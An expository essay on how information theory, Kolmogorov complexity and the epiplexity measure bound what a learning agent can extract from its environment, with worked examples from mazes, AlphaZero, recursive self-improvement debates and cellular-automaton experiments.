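# How the complexity of an environment limits what an agent can learn from it

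## The agent, its environment and what "exceed" can mean

A learning agent is a program, animal or person that uses data about its surroundings to improve its behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent can become more complex, or more capable, than the source it learned from. The answer may also depend on whether the agent can act on that source or only read records of it. Information theory, the theory of computation and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by acting) are all relevant to the question, but they define "complexity" differently, which causes much of the disagreement.

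Go is a board game with very few rules. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started from those rules, without any human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It began with random moves and within 24 hours played all three at a superhuman level. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it is hard to say where the information in AlphaZero's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) came from. The rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the trained model is large and plays better than any person.

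A large language model, by contrast, first learns from text that people wrote, and this part of its training rewards only predicting that text. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests the assumption that such a model can therefore at best match the people it imitates. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect superhuman agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reports their view that AI systems will soon have little more to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based on this view. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and plans to build superintelligence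 with the methods behind the game-playing programs. But according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still see a lot of potential in language models.

AlphaGo Zero and language models differ in more than whether they learn by acting or by reading, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that acting removes a limit that reading imposes. Go has an exact score, and a computer can practise it as often as its owners will pay for. Calling AlphaGo Zero "stronger than any person" also compares it with people who supplied none of its games, whereas the worry about language models is whether they can exceed the people who wrote their data. We need some vocabulary to keep these comparisons separate.

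### Agents, rewards and a small maze

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides the problem into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which comprises "everything outside the agent" (chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). At each step, the agent observes the environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a number, and a new state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Its policy gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state.

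Suppose a program steers a simulated mouse through a T-shaped maze. Before the first run, an experimenter flips a fair coin to decide whether to put the cheese at the end of the left or right arm, and she puts it in the same place for every later run. The states are the mouse's possible positions: the stem, the junction and the two ends. At the junction, the possible actions are "left" and "right". A run ends when the mouse reaches either end, with a reward of 1 for the cheese and 0 for the empty end. A policy that turns left half the time earns 0.5 per run on average wherever the cheese is. The best policy earns 1 per run, and differs only in using one fact about the maze, which is which arm holds the cheese.

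The same terms apply to AlphaZero. The state is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. The reward comes only at the end of the game, as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so the program has to learn which of its moves led to the result. A neural network takes the position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the expected result. A search through possible continuations then refines the choice of move.

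### Three ways of learning

An agent may learn from a fixed dataset, which was collected before learning began and which the agent cannot add to. For the maze, this could be a log of another mouse's runs. One recorded visit to either end is enough to show where the cheese is, but if the other mouse always stopped at the junction, the agent cannot learn the answer from the log. A language model that learns to predict a collection of existing text is another example. Learning from a fixed dataset is the usual case of one-way extraction, in which the agent's actions have no effect on what it sees next. Watching the maze through a live camera is also one-way extraction, even though new data keep arriving.

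In interactive learning, the agent's actions determine which data it receives next. Silver and Sutton call such data "experience" and define it as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment (quoted in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025). The program that steers the mouse can learn the answer by trying the left arm once, whatever earlier mice did. The maze is an unchanging environment, which means that the rules that turn a state and an action into a reward and a next state stay the same, even though the state changes at every step.

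An environment can also change as the agent improves. The experimenter might add a fork to the maze each time the program masters the existing ones, so that what there is to learn depends on how much the program has already learned. The best-known example is self-play, in which copies of one agent, or one agent in different roles, compete with each other or set each other tasks.

The word "environment" is also ambiguous in self-play. Under Sutton and Barto's definition, the opponent is part of the environment, so a Go program that plays against its own latest version faces an environment that gets harder with every improvement. The same computation can equally well be described with both players as the agent, which leaves only the rules of Go as the environment, and these are simple and never change. Anyone who says that AlphaGo Zero became more complex than its environment must mean the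 rules, because an environment that includes a copy of the program is at least roughly as complex as the program.

### Entropy, mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured the uncertainty in a random source by its entropy. The entropy, in bits, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none, because an observer learns nothing from the flip. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, restate Shannon's theorem that the best code for a source needs, on average, at least as many bits per message as the entropy and at most one bit more.

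Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by observing another. It equals the entropy of Y minus the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). In the maze, Y is the place of the cheese, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and X is the direction of a lamp at the junction, which the experimenter sets once to point left or right. A lamp that always points to the cheese carries 1 bit about its place, and a lamp set at random carries 0. If the lamp has a three-in-four chance of pointing to the cheese, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain and the lamp carries only 0.19. Mutual information is symmetric, so observing the place of the cheese gives the same number of bits about the lamp's direction.

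Both of these measures need probabilities, but Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proposed independently in the 1960s, needs only an object. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. A million zeros have a very short program, "print 0 a million times", and the length of such a program varies mostly with the bits needed to write down the number of zeros. Grünwald and Vitányi give a bound for n zeros of log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits plus a constant. For a million zeros, that is about 29 bits plus the constant. A million flips of a fair coin, written as zeros and ones, will almost certainly need about a million bits, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in a million has a program 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

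The first million binary digits of π look as patternless as coin flips, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program generates them. The measure depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, since a translator of fixed length turns programs in one language into programs in another. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Compressing a trained network gives an upper bound on its complexity, but no general procedure can find how much shorter the shortest program is.

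Entropy is a property of a source, while Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a single object, and the two can differ greatly. If a sender flips a coin to choose which of two novels to transmit, the source has an entropy of 1 bit, however many bits it would take to write out either novel. For a source whose probabilities a program can compute, Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the expected complexity of its outputs exceeds its entropy by no more than the complexity of the probability distribution, plus a constant, so the two measures are close on average when the source is simple. Neither measure distinguishes pattern from noise, and random bits score as high as possible on both. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose epiplexity, which measures the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data.

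### Four meanings of "exceed"

The claim that an agent has exceeded its source may mean that the agent holds more information about the environment than it received. If E is the unknown features of the environment, D the data that reached the agent, and M everything the agent has stored at the end, the claim is that the mutual information I(M;E) is larger than I(D;E). A program would meet this condition if its memory reliably matched the place of the cheese even though it had seen neither the lamp nor the end of either arm. Whatever the designers built in must count as received, or a program into which somebody had typed the answer would qualify. The measure is also of little use for Go. A player who has the rules has no uncertainty left about them, so E has zero entropy and the mutual information is zero, no matter how well the player plays.

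A different claim is that the agent has greater Kolmogorov complexity than its environment, meaning that its shortest description is longer. This can be true even if the agent neither describes the environment nor is of any use in it. Filling the program's memory with a million coin flips makes it far more complex than the maze, but it doesn't find the cheese any more often. AlphaZero is puzzling because its weights seem both to require a long description and to be useful, even though the rules are so short.

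Most people who ask whether language models can surpass humans are asking about performance. Zhang and colleagues say that a model trained on the answers of several experts achieves "transcendence" if its average reward on a set of test inputs is higher than the best expert's. If three experts score 60, 70 and 75, the model has to score above 75, and beating their average of about 68 is not enough. The result applies only to the chosen reward and inputs, so a model might surpass its sources in chess openings and fall short of them in endgames. It also depends on who produced the data. AlphaGo Zero learned from games played by its own versions, so by this standard it had to beat those versions, not human professionals.

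The most ambitious claim is that a system can improve without end. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal version in terms of an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next. The system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable. Novelty means that if the observer's predictions are frozen at any point, they will always fit some later product worse than the ones before it. Learnability means that a longer history always helps the observer predict what follows. A television showing random static is not novel in this sense, because the observer soon knows the statistics of the static and has nothing more to learn. A television that someone keeps switching between unrelated channels continues to surprise the observer but is not learnable, because past channels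 give no clue to the next. The paper also distinguishes systems that remain open-ended on every timescale from those that do so only up to some time horizon.

This definition concerns an observer's predictions, not the agent's score, and the two can diverge. Improvement "without end" can also have a limit. An agent that wins 90% of its games, then 99%, then 99.9%, may keep improving forever but never pass 100%.

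One small case shows that some of the four claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the cheese is on the left, and the log comes from a mouse that knows this but is careless and turns left in only nine runs out of ten. A program that reads the log and then always turns left earns 1 per run, compared with the mouse's 0.9, so it outperforms the producer of its data. But it has no information about the cheese beyond what was in the log. Its one-line policy is shorter than a description of the maze, and it cannot improve further, because no policy in this maze earns more than 1. A theorem that agents cannot hold more information about an environment than they have received would therefore not rule out this program's success.

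## What no amount of processing can add

There is such a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let W stand for the unknown features of the environment, X for the data that reach the agent, and Y for whatever the agent computes from the data, such as a summary, a prediction or a set of trained weights. The three form a chain, W → X → Y, if the environment affects Y only through X. For every such chain,

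I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W),

so the agent's results carry no more information about the environment than the data did.

Someone who already knows X learns nothing more about W from Y, because Y is connected to W only through X. Therefore H(W|X,Y) = H(W|X). Someone who knows only Y may become less uncertain about W by seeing X, but cannot, on average, become more uncertain, so H(W|X,Y) ≤ H(W|Y). Grünwald and Vitányi derive this general property of entropy from the definitions. Together, the two results give H(W|X) ≤ H(W|Y). Mutual information with W is H(W) minus the uncertainty that remains, so Y has at most as much mutual information with W as X does.

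The processing can be of any kind and take any amount of time, and it can use the agent's own coin flips as long as these have no connection with W. In the maze, a lamp with a three-in-four chance of pointing to the cheese carries 0.19 bits about the cheese's location. A program whose only input is the lamp therefore cannot end up with more than 0.19 bits, even if it simulates mazes for a year. Processing often loses information, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the experimenter resets the lamp before every run, with the same three-in-four chance, and the program records 100 readings. The number of times the lamp pointed left carries as much information about the cheese's location as the full list does, because the order of the readings is irrelevant. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. This one takes up 7 bits instead of 100, and it makes the two sides of the inequality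 equal.

### An eight-bit secret

Suppose the environment contains a secret string of eight binary digits, generated by flipping a fair coin eight times. All 256 strings are equally likely, so the secret has an entropy of 8 bits. A fixed dataset shows only the first three digits. It carries 3 bits about the secret and leaves 5 bits of uncertainty, which means 32 equally likely strings. No program can use this dataset to guess the whole secret with a probability above 1 in 32. A faster computer doesn't help, because the dataset contains no information about the other five digits. Even if the program generated a million strings that begin with the right three digits and trained on them, it would still have no information about the other five.

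If the program can ask about the remaining digits one at a time, it can learn them all with five questions. No smaller number is always enough, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. A poorly chosen question yields much less. If the environment only confirms or rejects guesses at the whole string, the first reply carries about 0.2 bits on average, and the program may need 31 guesses to be certain.

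These answers don't violate the inequality, because they are new data about the secret. They belong to X, so I(X;W) rises from 3 bits to 8. The program would do equally well if someone added the five missing digits to the dataset. In this example, asking questions helps only because it supplies data that the dataset lacks.

The figure of 1 in 32 also depends on what the program knew beforehand. If the secret were always a palindrome, and the programmer had built in this fact, the first three digits would leave only two candidates. The program would then guess right half the time, but the programmer would have supplied the extra information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) points out that a preference for short descriptions does not escape the data-processing inequality. A general preference for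 simple strings helps if the people who choose secrets favour them too, but it gains nothing if the secret is chosen by flipping a fair coin.

### The same limit for single objects

The data-processing inequality is about averages over a random source, whereas a trained network or a text is a single object. Kolmogorov complexity provides a bound for that case. Let x be any string and f any transformation that a computer can carry out, and let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes f. Then

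K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

This is true because we can build a program for f(x) from the shortest program for x, the shortest program for f, and a few fixed instructions that run the second on the output of the first. The shortest program for f(x) can be no longer than this one. The constant c is the length of the fixed instructions, which are the same for every x and f.

For a learning agent, x could be a dataset, f the training procedure and f(x) the trained weights. If the dataset compresses to 1 gigabyte and the training program takes up 1 megabyte, the shortest description of the weights is at most 1.001 gigabytes plus the constant, even if the weights fill 100 gigabytes on disk. Any random numbers used in training count as part of x. If AlphaZero's random moves came from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers, then the rules,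 the training program, the seed and the length of training describe the weights completely, apart from the effects of timing differences between processors. The weights look complex only to an observer who lacks the computing power to rerun the training.

This bound limits how complex an output can be, but not how much information it contains about another string. A version of mutual information for individual strings measures this. It is roughly the number of bits by which having one string shortens the shortest program for the other. Grünwald and Vitányi remark that it is "not evident at all" that processing cannot increase this quantity, though the law does hold to within some precision. If a transformation f uses no randomness and f(x) helps to describe a string y, then x helps nearly as much, because anyone who has x can compute f(x) first. The gain is therefore at most K(f) plus a constant.

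The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved non-growth results of this kind. As Zenil and colleagues summarise them, processing cannot systematically create unbounded algorithmic information absent from the inputs. A program can still gain information by luck. Twenty coin flips will match a secret of 20 binary digits about once in a million attempts, and a program that produced the match would store the secret without having received it. But no procedure can do this reliably, and without an outside check, nothing would distinguish the match from the misses.

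### A program that rewrites itself

These bounds matter to a debate about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system improves itself and so gets better at making further improvements. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted to the SL4 mailing list, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulated environment in which agents raise their own intelligence without outside advice or an outside test of fitness. One argument he listed against this possibility was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity than its own.

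Taken literally, this is false. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample from a message by Peter de Blanc, in which a machine outputs a copy of itself with the model number increased by one. The machine has infinitely many descendants, all different, but only finitely many machines can be as simple as the first one or simpler, so some descendant must be more complex than the first machine. The earliest such descendant is also more complex than its own parent, since the parent is no more complex than the first machine. McCabe accepted the example and replied with the bound on K(f(x)), which allows an output to be slightly more complex than its input.

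Mahoney drafted a paper that September on how far these small increases can add up. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports the draft's definitions and main result. A goal is a function that scores every possible output, and a program has that goal if its score keeps rising, without a maximum, the longer it runs. When given a special input, the program outputs its successor. The first program counts as recursively self-improving if this produces an endless sequence of programs, each better than the last at the same goal. Mahoney's result is that the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

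If we applied the bound on K(f(x)) to each rewrite separately, every rewrite could add a constant number of bits, and a million rewrites could add a million times as much. But nobody needs a record of the rewrites to reconstruct the latest version. Version 1 outputs version 2, version 2 outputs version 3, and so on, so a short loop can recreate version n from version 1 and the number n alone. Writing Pₙ for the nth version,

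K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c′,

where c′ is another constant. After a million versions, log₂ n is about 20 bits, and the next term adds about 9 bits of overhead for marking where the number ends. After a trillion versions the two terms come to about 51 bits. These are upper limits, and a later version can also be simpler than an earlier one.

Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is right if "knowledge" means facts about the outside world that nobody could compute from the starting program. But a short program that runs long enough can calculate a great deal of other knowledge, such as the proof of a theorem or the best move in a chess position.

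The bound also doesn't limit the score. Suppose the goal is to output a large number. Version n, given t steps, outputs n × t, and its successor is the same program with n increased by one. The millionth version scores a million times as high as the first in the same time, but its description is at most about 29 bits longer, plus the constant. This is not what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes messages in which Mahoney called his own self-improving program "rather trivial". Two days after announcing the draft, he agreed that under its definitions a self-rewriting program was no different from an ordinary program whose output would improve with more time.

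### The assumption of no outside input

The logarithmic bound applies only if the program receives no information after the start. If it receives even one outside bit at each step, the derivation fails, because reconstructing version n then also requires the list of those bits, which can add up to a million bits after a million steps. In the messages that Denis quotes, Mahoney excludes such input by restricting recursive self-improvement to systems that use only the information they had at the start. He says that processes such as machine learning, human education and evolution do not qualify, but that examples such as books on how to write books and the computer-aided design of faster computers might. In practice, even these use outside information, since engineers measure the chips they build and authors find out what readers think of their books.

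So the bound doesn't apply to an agent that keeps observing its environment, whether or not its actions affect what it sees. McCabe similarly wrote that the input to any real device is so complex that the whole issue is moot. Mahoney estimates that about 10 million bits of genetic information produce a human brain that can learn a billion bits. If both figures measured shortest descriptions, about 99% of what such a brain could hold would have to come from outside the genome, through the senses or by chance.

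The data-processing inequality applies even to an agent that receives data all its life, provided that X includes everything the agent has received so far. It therefore limits what the agent can know at any moment, but not how much more it could learn from its environment.

### Speed, skill and usefulness

In all of these theorems, a fact that follows from the data counts as already present, even if computing it would take longer than the age of the universe. Zenil and colleagues write that conservation of information sets a ceiling but "does not choose an empirical method". Two agents with the same data and the same ceiling can differ enormously in how much they work out, and so in how well they act.

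Some arguments against self-improvement overlook this. Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction in which a program that cannot solve a certain problem rewrites itself and then solves it. Because the program did the rewriting itself, he argues, it could solve the problem all along, contradicting the assumption. But this treats being able to solve a problem eventually as the same as being able to solve it now, and a program can become faster without new information about the world. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* notes that a machine with unlimited time and memory could simulate any machine it is able to build, but that the machine it builds may run much faster than the simulation.

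Such improvements can still run out for other reasons. Yampolskiy imagines running a program that makes other programs faster on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it would stop getting faster. His figures are illustrative, but they show that a closed process can stop improving long before it reaches any limit on information.

Usefulness is also separate from complexity. McCabe observes that the Kolmogorov complexity of a billion personal computers is probably within a few orders of magnitude of that of one, though they can do far more work. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* distinguishes the mathematical definition of complexity from the everyday sense of the word, which suggests a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears. By the mathematical definition, the quickest way for a program to become more complex is to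 fill its memory with coin flips, which did nothing for the program in the maze. A million flips add far more complexity than a million rounds of rewriting without them, which could add only about 29 bits.

An improvement can even make a program simpler. Suppose a program looks up sums in a table with a million entries, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, and one entry in a hundred is wrong at random. A short rule generates the correct table. To describe the faulty one, we also have to specify which entries are wrong, which takes about 80,000 bits, and what each wrong entry contains. Correcting the errors makes the program better at addition and lowers its Kolmogorov complexity by more than 80,000 bits.

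## How simple rules can produce a complex agent

The rule that generates a correct addition table is short, and a computer can apply it instantly. Other short rules take so long to apply that knowing them is little help. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025) gives an example based on Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A short program could produce every theorem that Lean accepts by going through all finite strings of symbols and keeping those that pass the check. But even with only ten symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, so the program would never get to most proofs of even that length. Mathematicians find proofs using lemmas, analogies and techniques, none of which appear in the code.

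The rules of Go determine the best move on any board, but a player with a minute to move cannot work it out. An agent may therefore have a lot to learn in an environment with a short description. Logical depth measures how much computation it takes to derive the consequences from the description. Epiplexity applies to learners that have too little time for that computation.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in 1988 to measure "the amount of computational work required to expose" a string's "buried redundancy" (quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?*, 2023). He first considered using the running time of the shortest program that outputs the string. But if two programs have almost the same length and very different running times, a small change can decide which is shortest and make the depth jump. Bennett therefore defined the depth of a string at significance level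 s as the least time needed to compute it with a program at most s bits longer than the shortest one.

A million ones are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips have the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, but they are shallow too, because their shortest program contains the flips and only has to copy them out. The digits of π also have a short program, but as *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) notes, that program takes a non-negligible amount of time to compute them, so they are deeper than a row of ones. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) offers another likely example, the central column of a pattern that a fixed rule builds row by row. Computing the first N entries takes about N² operations, or about a trillion for a million entries, because the program must also fill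 in the rows around the column. Depth is hard to establish for certain, since someone may still find a shortcut.

Logical depth is the number of steps a nearly shortest program takes to finish, so it doesn't show how much an agent could learn. An agent usually has neither that program nor the time to run it, and may do better with a much longer program that takes shortcuts.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

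Suppose you want to send a dataset to someone who has a computer. You could first send a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then send the data encoded using these probabilities. Data with probability p take log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so a program that predicts well makes the encoded data short. But a program that predicts better may be longer. Statisticians choose between models by looking for the smallest combined length of program and encoded data, a criterion called minimum description length.

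Finzi and colleagues add a time limit. For a random source X and a limit of T steps, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the outputs of X. Only programs that can both calculate probabilities and generate samples within the limit are eligible. The epiplexity of X is the length of the winning program, S_T(X) = |P*|. Its time-bounded entropy is the average cost of the data once the receiver has that program, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. In the machine-learning case, X is a whole dataset and not a single example.

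Suppose the data are 10,000 binary digits, and two programs run within the time limit. The first is 300 bits long and predicts nine digits in ten correctly, so encoding the data with its predictions takes about 0.47 bits per digit. The second is 6,000 bits long and predicts every digit. The first program gives the smaller total, about 5,000 bits, so the epiplexity is 300 bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 4,700. A larger dataset can justify learning more structure. If the dataset grows to 20,000 digits, the first program's total rises to about 9,700 bits. The second program now gives the smaller total, and the epiplexity rises to 6,000 bits.

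Now suppose a third program is 100 bits long and also predicts every digit, but runs too slowly to meet the time limit. If we raise the limit far enough, this program becomes the best one, and the epiplexity falls to 100 bits even though the data haven't changed. Only a learner with too little time to run it needs the 6,000-bit program.

Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability, and longer programs can't predict the flips any better. Almost all their information is time-bounded entropy. A strictly alternating string of zeros and ones has very little of either. When a secure pseudorandom generator expands a random seed of k bits into n bits, the output's Shannon entropy is only k. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any learner whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the output's time-bounded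 entropy is close to n, while its epiplexity stays close to a constant. So to such a learner, a million bits expanded from a 256-bit seed look like a million coin flips.

A deterministic process has therefore created about n − k bits of apparent randomness. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because a learner with unlimited time could try every seed and would find only k bits of uncertainty.

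However, apparent randomness doesn't make an agent more capable, and it is harder to prove that simple processes can create a lot of structure. The proof that high epiplexity exists assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. It shows that for some sources, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, so doubling n adds only a constant number of bits to the guaranteed amount. The proof is also a counting argument that doesn't identify any particular source. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments.

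### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. They measure how much a network has learned by counting the information that went into training it. Counting the bits it takes up on disk would overstate how much it has learned, because a huge network trained on a few examples is still nearly as simple as its starting point.

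Imagine that a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of training data, or token, using the network's current probabilities. Both then train their networks on this token, so the two copies stay identical, and they move on to the next one. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. To estimate the cost of the network alone, Finzi and colleagues subtract what the same data would cost under the final network:

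|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)],

where Zᵢ is a token, Pᵢ the network just before it trains on that token, and P_M the final network. The cost per token is the loss that engineers routinely plot during training, so the estimate is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. If the loss is 4 bits per token for the first 1,000 tokens and 3 bits from then on, the estimate is 1,000 bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls at once, so the area is small in both cases. To find the best trade-off for a given amount of computation, they train networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and pick the smallest total.

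They admit that this estimate is not rigorous. The two sums they subtract are only upper limits on the true complexities, so the difference between the sums could be higher or lower than the true difference. The argument also shows at most that a short program for the trained network exists, not that it runs in the time allowed.

They therefore use a second method, described in full in *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026). A "student" network generates candidates for its own training data with a pseudorandom generator, and a "teacher" network trained on real data selects which of them the student trains on. A receiver with the same student and generator can recreate every candidate, so the sender only has to transmit the teacher's selections. This takes few bits when the two networks make similar predictions. The result is a valid description of the student, though not of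 the teacher. The description never gets shorter when the student forgets something, so it can include information that the final network no longer contains.

Finzi and colleagues find that the loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger than this stricter one. The two mostly rank similar datasets in the same order, though this isn't guaranteed, so comparisons between datasets are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. The stricter method also gives plausible results on familiar data. When Qiu and colleagues applied it to 5 billion tokens of each kind, random strings and repeating strings contained little structure, images contained more, and text contained the most. They also found that larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, so a network's size is a poor guide to how complex it has become. Both methods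 measure a training run, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither naturally provides a signal that takes little compute and could steer training directly.

### Three rules with descriptions of equal length

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, all the cells update at once, and each cell's new state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns a new state to each combination. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, so specifying one takes only 8 bits.

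Finzi and colleagues compared three cellular automaton rules. They generated random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times to each row, and trained the type of network used in language models, without any text, to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens. The first row fully determines the final row, so the final row's Shannon entropy given the first is zero for all three rules.

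| Rule | New state of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low | Falls quickly, then levels off |
| 30 | The left neighbour's state, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low | Doesn't fall |
| 54 | The cell's own state, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High | Keeps falling as compute increases |

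Rule 15 is easy to predict because each step moves the row one cell to the right and swaps zeros and ones. After 48 steps the swaps have cancelled out, so if the ends of the row are joined, each cell holds the value that started 48 places to its left. Under rule 30, the final state of a cell can depend on the whole row, and the models found no pattern they could use. Rule 54 produces small structures that travel along the row and collide, so a model can keep learning more about them.

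The three rules are equally long and take about the same amount of computation to run, so neither a short description nor a long computation is enough to make an environment instructive. An agent trained to predict rule 54 would acquire many bits of structure that aren't in the rule's 8 bits, while one trained on rule 30 would predict no better at the end than at the start.

The results depend on the type of learner. An ordinary program needs only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates to apply rule 30 to a row 48 times, which is much less work than a language model does to process the row. If such a program counted, rule 30 would have hardly any time-bounded entropy, and rule 54 would have low epiplexity. The high values reflect what these networks could learn by training, not what the best program could do in the same time. Finzi and colleagues mention that the definition can be narrowed to the models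 that a given training procedure can reach. That narrower definition is the most sensible way to read these measurements.

### Hidden inputs

In these experiments the model saw the complete starting row. If the model can't see part of it, predicting well may require a skill that wasn't used to produce the data. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that can predict the name of the murderer at the end of a mystery novel must have worked out from the evidence who did it. The novelist may never have had to do this, because she could choose the murderer first and then write the clues.

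One experiment tested the idea by running rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, a task small enough for a network to learn. The program that generated the data applied the rule to the whole starting row, but the model received that row without its first h cells. The model had to predict the result without knowing which of 2ʰ possible starting rows had produced it. The lowest loss it can reach is h bits per row, because each hidden cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others.

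The trained models reached this loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. This would make sense if a model ran every possible starting row through the rule and eliminated candidates as it saw more of the final row. With 5 hidden cells there are 32 candidates, and with 10 there are 1,024. The measured epiplexity also rose as the model had to infer more cells. That measurement applies to networks, however. A conventional program could go through the candidates in a loop only a few instructions long, so the shortest program may grow less than the estimate does.

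A second experiment used Markov chains to pose a problem with an efficient solution. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. With eight symbols, a table of 64 probabilities describes the chain completely. For each example, the researchers drew a random table, used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols, and showed the model the table with the entries for h symbols removed. If the probabilities for what follows C are missing, the model can still estimate them by counting what came after each earlier C in the sequence.

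When h is 0, the model only has to read the table, and when h is 8, it only has to count. For values in between, it has to do both, and the measured epiplexity was higher than at either end. The final loss matched the theoretical value for a model that combines the two methods. The loss curves suggest that the models learned to read the table before they learned to count. The program that generated the data did no counting, because it had all the probabilities and only had to draw symbols from them.

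These models were trained only to predict the output of a process, but they learned to do something that the process itself didn't do. This weakens the argument that a model trained to imitate a simple source must itself be simple. As with AlphaZero, the programs and random seeds that produced these models still describe them completely, but a model needs the extra skill to predict quickly.

Finzi and colleagues suspect that the gap between the two programs can be arbitrarily large. If there were a general bound, it might take the form

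S_T(G(U)) ≤ |G| + c,

where G is the program that generates the data, U its random input and c a fixed constant, and the learner has somewhat more time than G needs. The epiplexity of the output could then never exceed the length of the generating program by more than c. They think it likely that no such constant exists, but they haven't proved it. For Kolmogorov complexity there is a simple bound for functions that can be inverted. A program for the inverse only has to try every possible input until one gives the right output, so it is at most a constant number of bits longer than the program for the function itself. With 32 unknown cells, that would mean trying up to about 4.3 billion inputs. A learner without time for this may need a longer program that is specific to the problem, and the authors doubt that one method would work for all problems.

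### Emergence, and what happens with more computing power

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce blocks that stay still, patterns that blink, "gliders" that move one cell diagonally every four steps, and "guns" that fire gliders. To find out where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps, you could update the grid 4,000 times or calculate that it will have moved 1,000 cells diagonally.

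The shortcut is much faster, but it takes a longer program. An observer who uses it has to recognise each type of object, store how it moves and know what happens when two objects collide. An observer with unlimited time would need none of this. Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this difference. They compare a slow observer with one that has far more computing power. A system shows emergence if both observers need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the slow observer needs a longer program than the fast one to predict many steps, and the gap grows without limit as the system gets larger. They expect the Game of Life to meet this definition, because a larger board has room for more kinds of pattern, but they haven't proved that it does.

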